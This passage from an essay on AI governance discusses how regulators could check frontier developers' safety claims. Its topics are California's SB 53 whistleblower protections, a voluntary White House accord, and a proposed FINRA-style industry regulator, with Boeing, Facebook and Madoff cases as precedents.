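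A statement that a risk is "low" is an opinion, so it is about as hard to challenge as an opinion in a prospectus. To show that a reported failure rate of 2% is false, the regulator would need to establish how the company defined a failure and then count the failures in its logs.

Strict penalties for false reporting could lead developers to write vaguer system cards, because precise claims make them easier to sue. SB 53 does little to prevent this, because it requires summaries of results but doesn't say they must include numbers. A law could require particular figures, such as the number of runs and failures in each test, so that developers couldn't avoid liability by leaving them out.

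A vague claim doesn't fully protect a company, though. In November 2018, after a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, Boeing assured the public that the aircraft was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". The SEC found that an internal review had already identified a safety problem with the plane's flight-control software, which Boeing was redesigning. A second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million and its former chief executive paid $1 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC could challenge the broad assurance because it had Boeing's internal records.

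### How employees can bring records to a regulator

Employees can tell a regulator about files it wouldn't otherwise know to request, and whistleblower laws protect them from losing their jobs for doing so. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees complained in an open letter that AI companies had only "weak obligations" to share what they knew about risks, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

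Suppose an engineer at the invented developer sees a colleague delete failures from a biology test to lower the failure rate from 10% to 2%. Under SB 53, she can report this to the attorney general, a federal authority, her superior or certain colleagues with power to investigate. Her employer can't use a contract to stop her. If the attorney general sues, the state can demand the rest of the logs.

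If the company then dismisses her, she has to show that her report probably contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on its response.

SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An accountant who noticed that the company had relabelled product work as safety would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report illegal conduct. Embedded evaluators also fall outside SB 53's protection because the developer doesn't employ them. The protection doesn't extend to disclosures to the press, such as those to Fortune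 that OpenAI's Superalignment team never got close to the computing power it had been promised.

Illinois also requires confidential reporting channels and protects employees who raise safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). New York removed the RAISE Act's ban on retaliation when it amended the law, but the state's general labour law still protects many whistleblowers. EU whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

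Employees of a listed developer can also report to the SEC, which may pay a whistleblower 10% to 30% of what it collects if the penalties exceed $1 million. This reward, which SB 53 does not offer, could matter to an employee whose savings are mostly in the company's shares.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary and sets no legal penalty for breaking it.

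The government got six large companies to publicly agree to outside checks without waiting for Congress, and evaluators can quote that promise when a company refuses them access. But a company that wants an easy check can still choose the evaluator and negotiate the terms. Kokotajlo told NPR that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

Consumer law might make the accord partly enforceable. If a signatory falsely advertised that it was keeping its pledges, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive, as it has done with privacy promises. Facebook settled FTC charges in 2011 that it had broken its privacy promises to users, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating the resulting order. It would be harder for the FTC to act against a developer that ignored the accord without claiming to follow it.

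### A regulator paid for by the industry

In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation, funded by brokers' fees, that regulates American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026). Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. The scheme would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States.

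An AI body modelled on FINRA could use industry fees to pay for specialists whom a government agency would struggle to afford, and it could run the same tests on every company's models. FINRA can demand records and testimony from its members and expel those that refuse, and a broker generally can't deal with the public without belonging to it. If an AI body had these powers, it could demand the results of all five runs of a test when a developer had published only the best.

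Nguyen and her co-authors worry about conflicts of interest from industry funding, so they would pay for the safety standards entirely with money from outside the industry and let developers fund shared testing tools. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the banks' own products, and the agencies gave high ratings to many that later failed. FINRA tries to avoid this problem by having more public than industry governors on its board, but the public governors can also have conflicts of interest.

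They also want funding commitments tied to guaranteed access, including to internal models, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either. A body that held pre-release access to every leading model would be an obvious target for spies. Because the science of testing is immature, they recommend certifying a developer's processes and monitoring it continuously rather than relying on a score from a single day.

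Bernard Madoff's fraud shows why regulators' access to the whole company matters. FINRA and its predecessor regularly examined his brokerage firm but missed the fraud, which he ran through an investment advisory business outside their jurisdiction. Similarly, an AI regulator that could test only models awaiting release might miss a dangerous model that a developer used internally.

Khan suggests a simpler alternative, in which the government assesses developers itself. With only about five frontier developers in the country, it could perhaps do this faster and more independently than a new private industry of assessors. OpenAI has proposed mandatory government tests before release, but the testers couldn't block a model, and the developer could release it if they missed their deadline. Anthropic has proposed that the government be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails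 its tests.

OpenAI's proposal would also replace state laws on the same risks with a federal one. Khan warns that Congress could cancel the state laws quickly, while agreed tests and qualified assessors would take years to develop. Developers could therefore lose their state duties, including California's ban on false statements and Illinois's audit requirement, before a working federal system existed.
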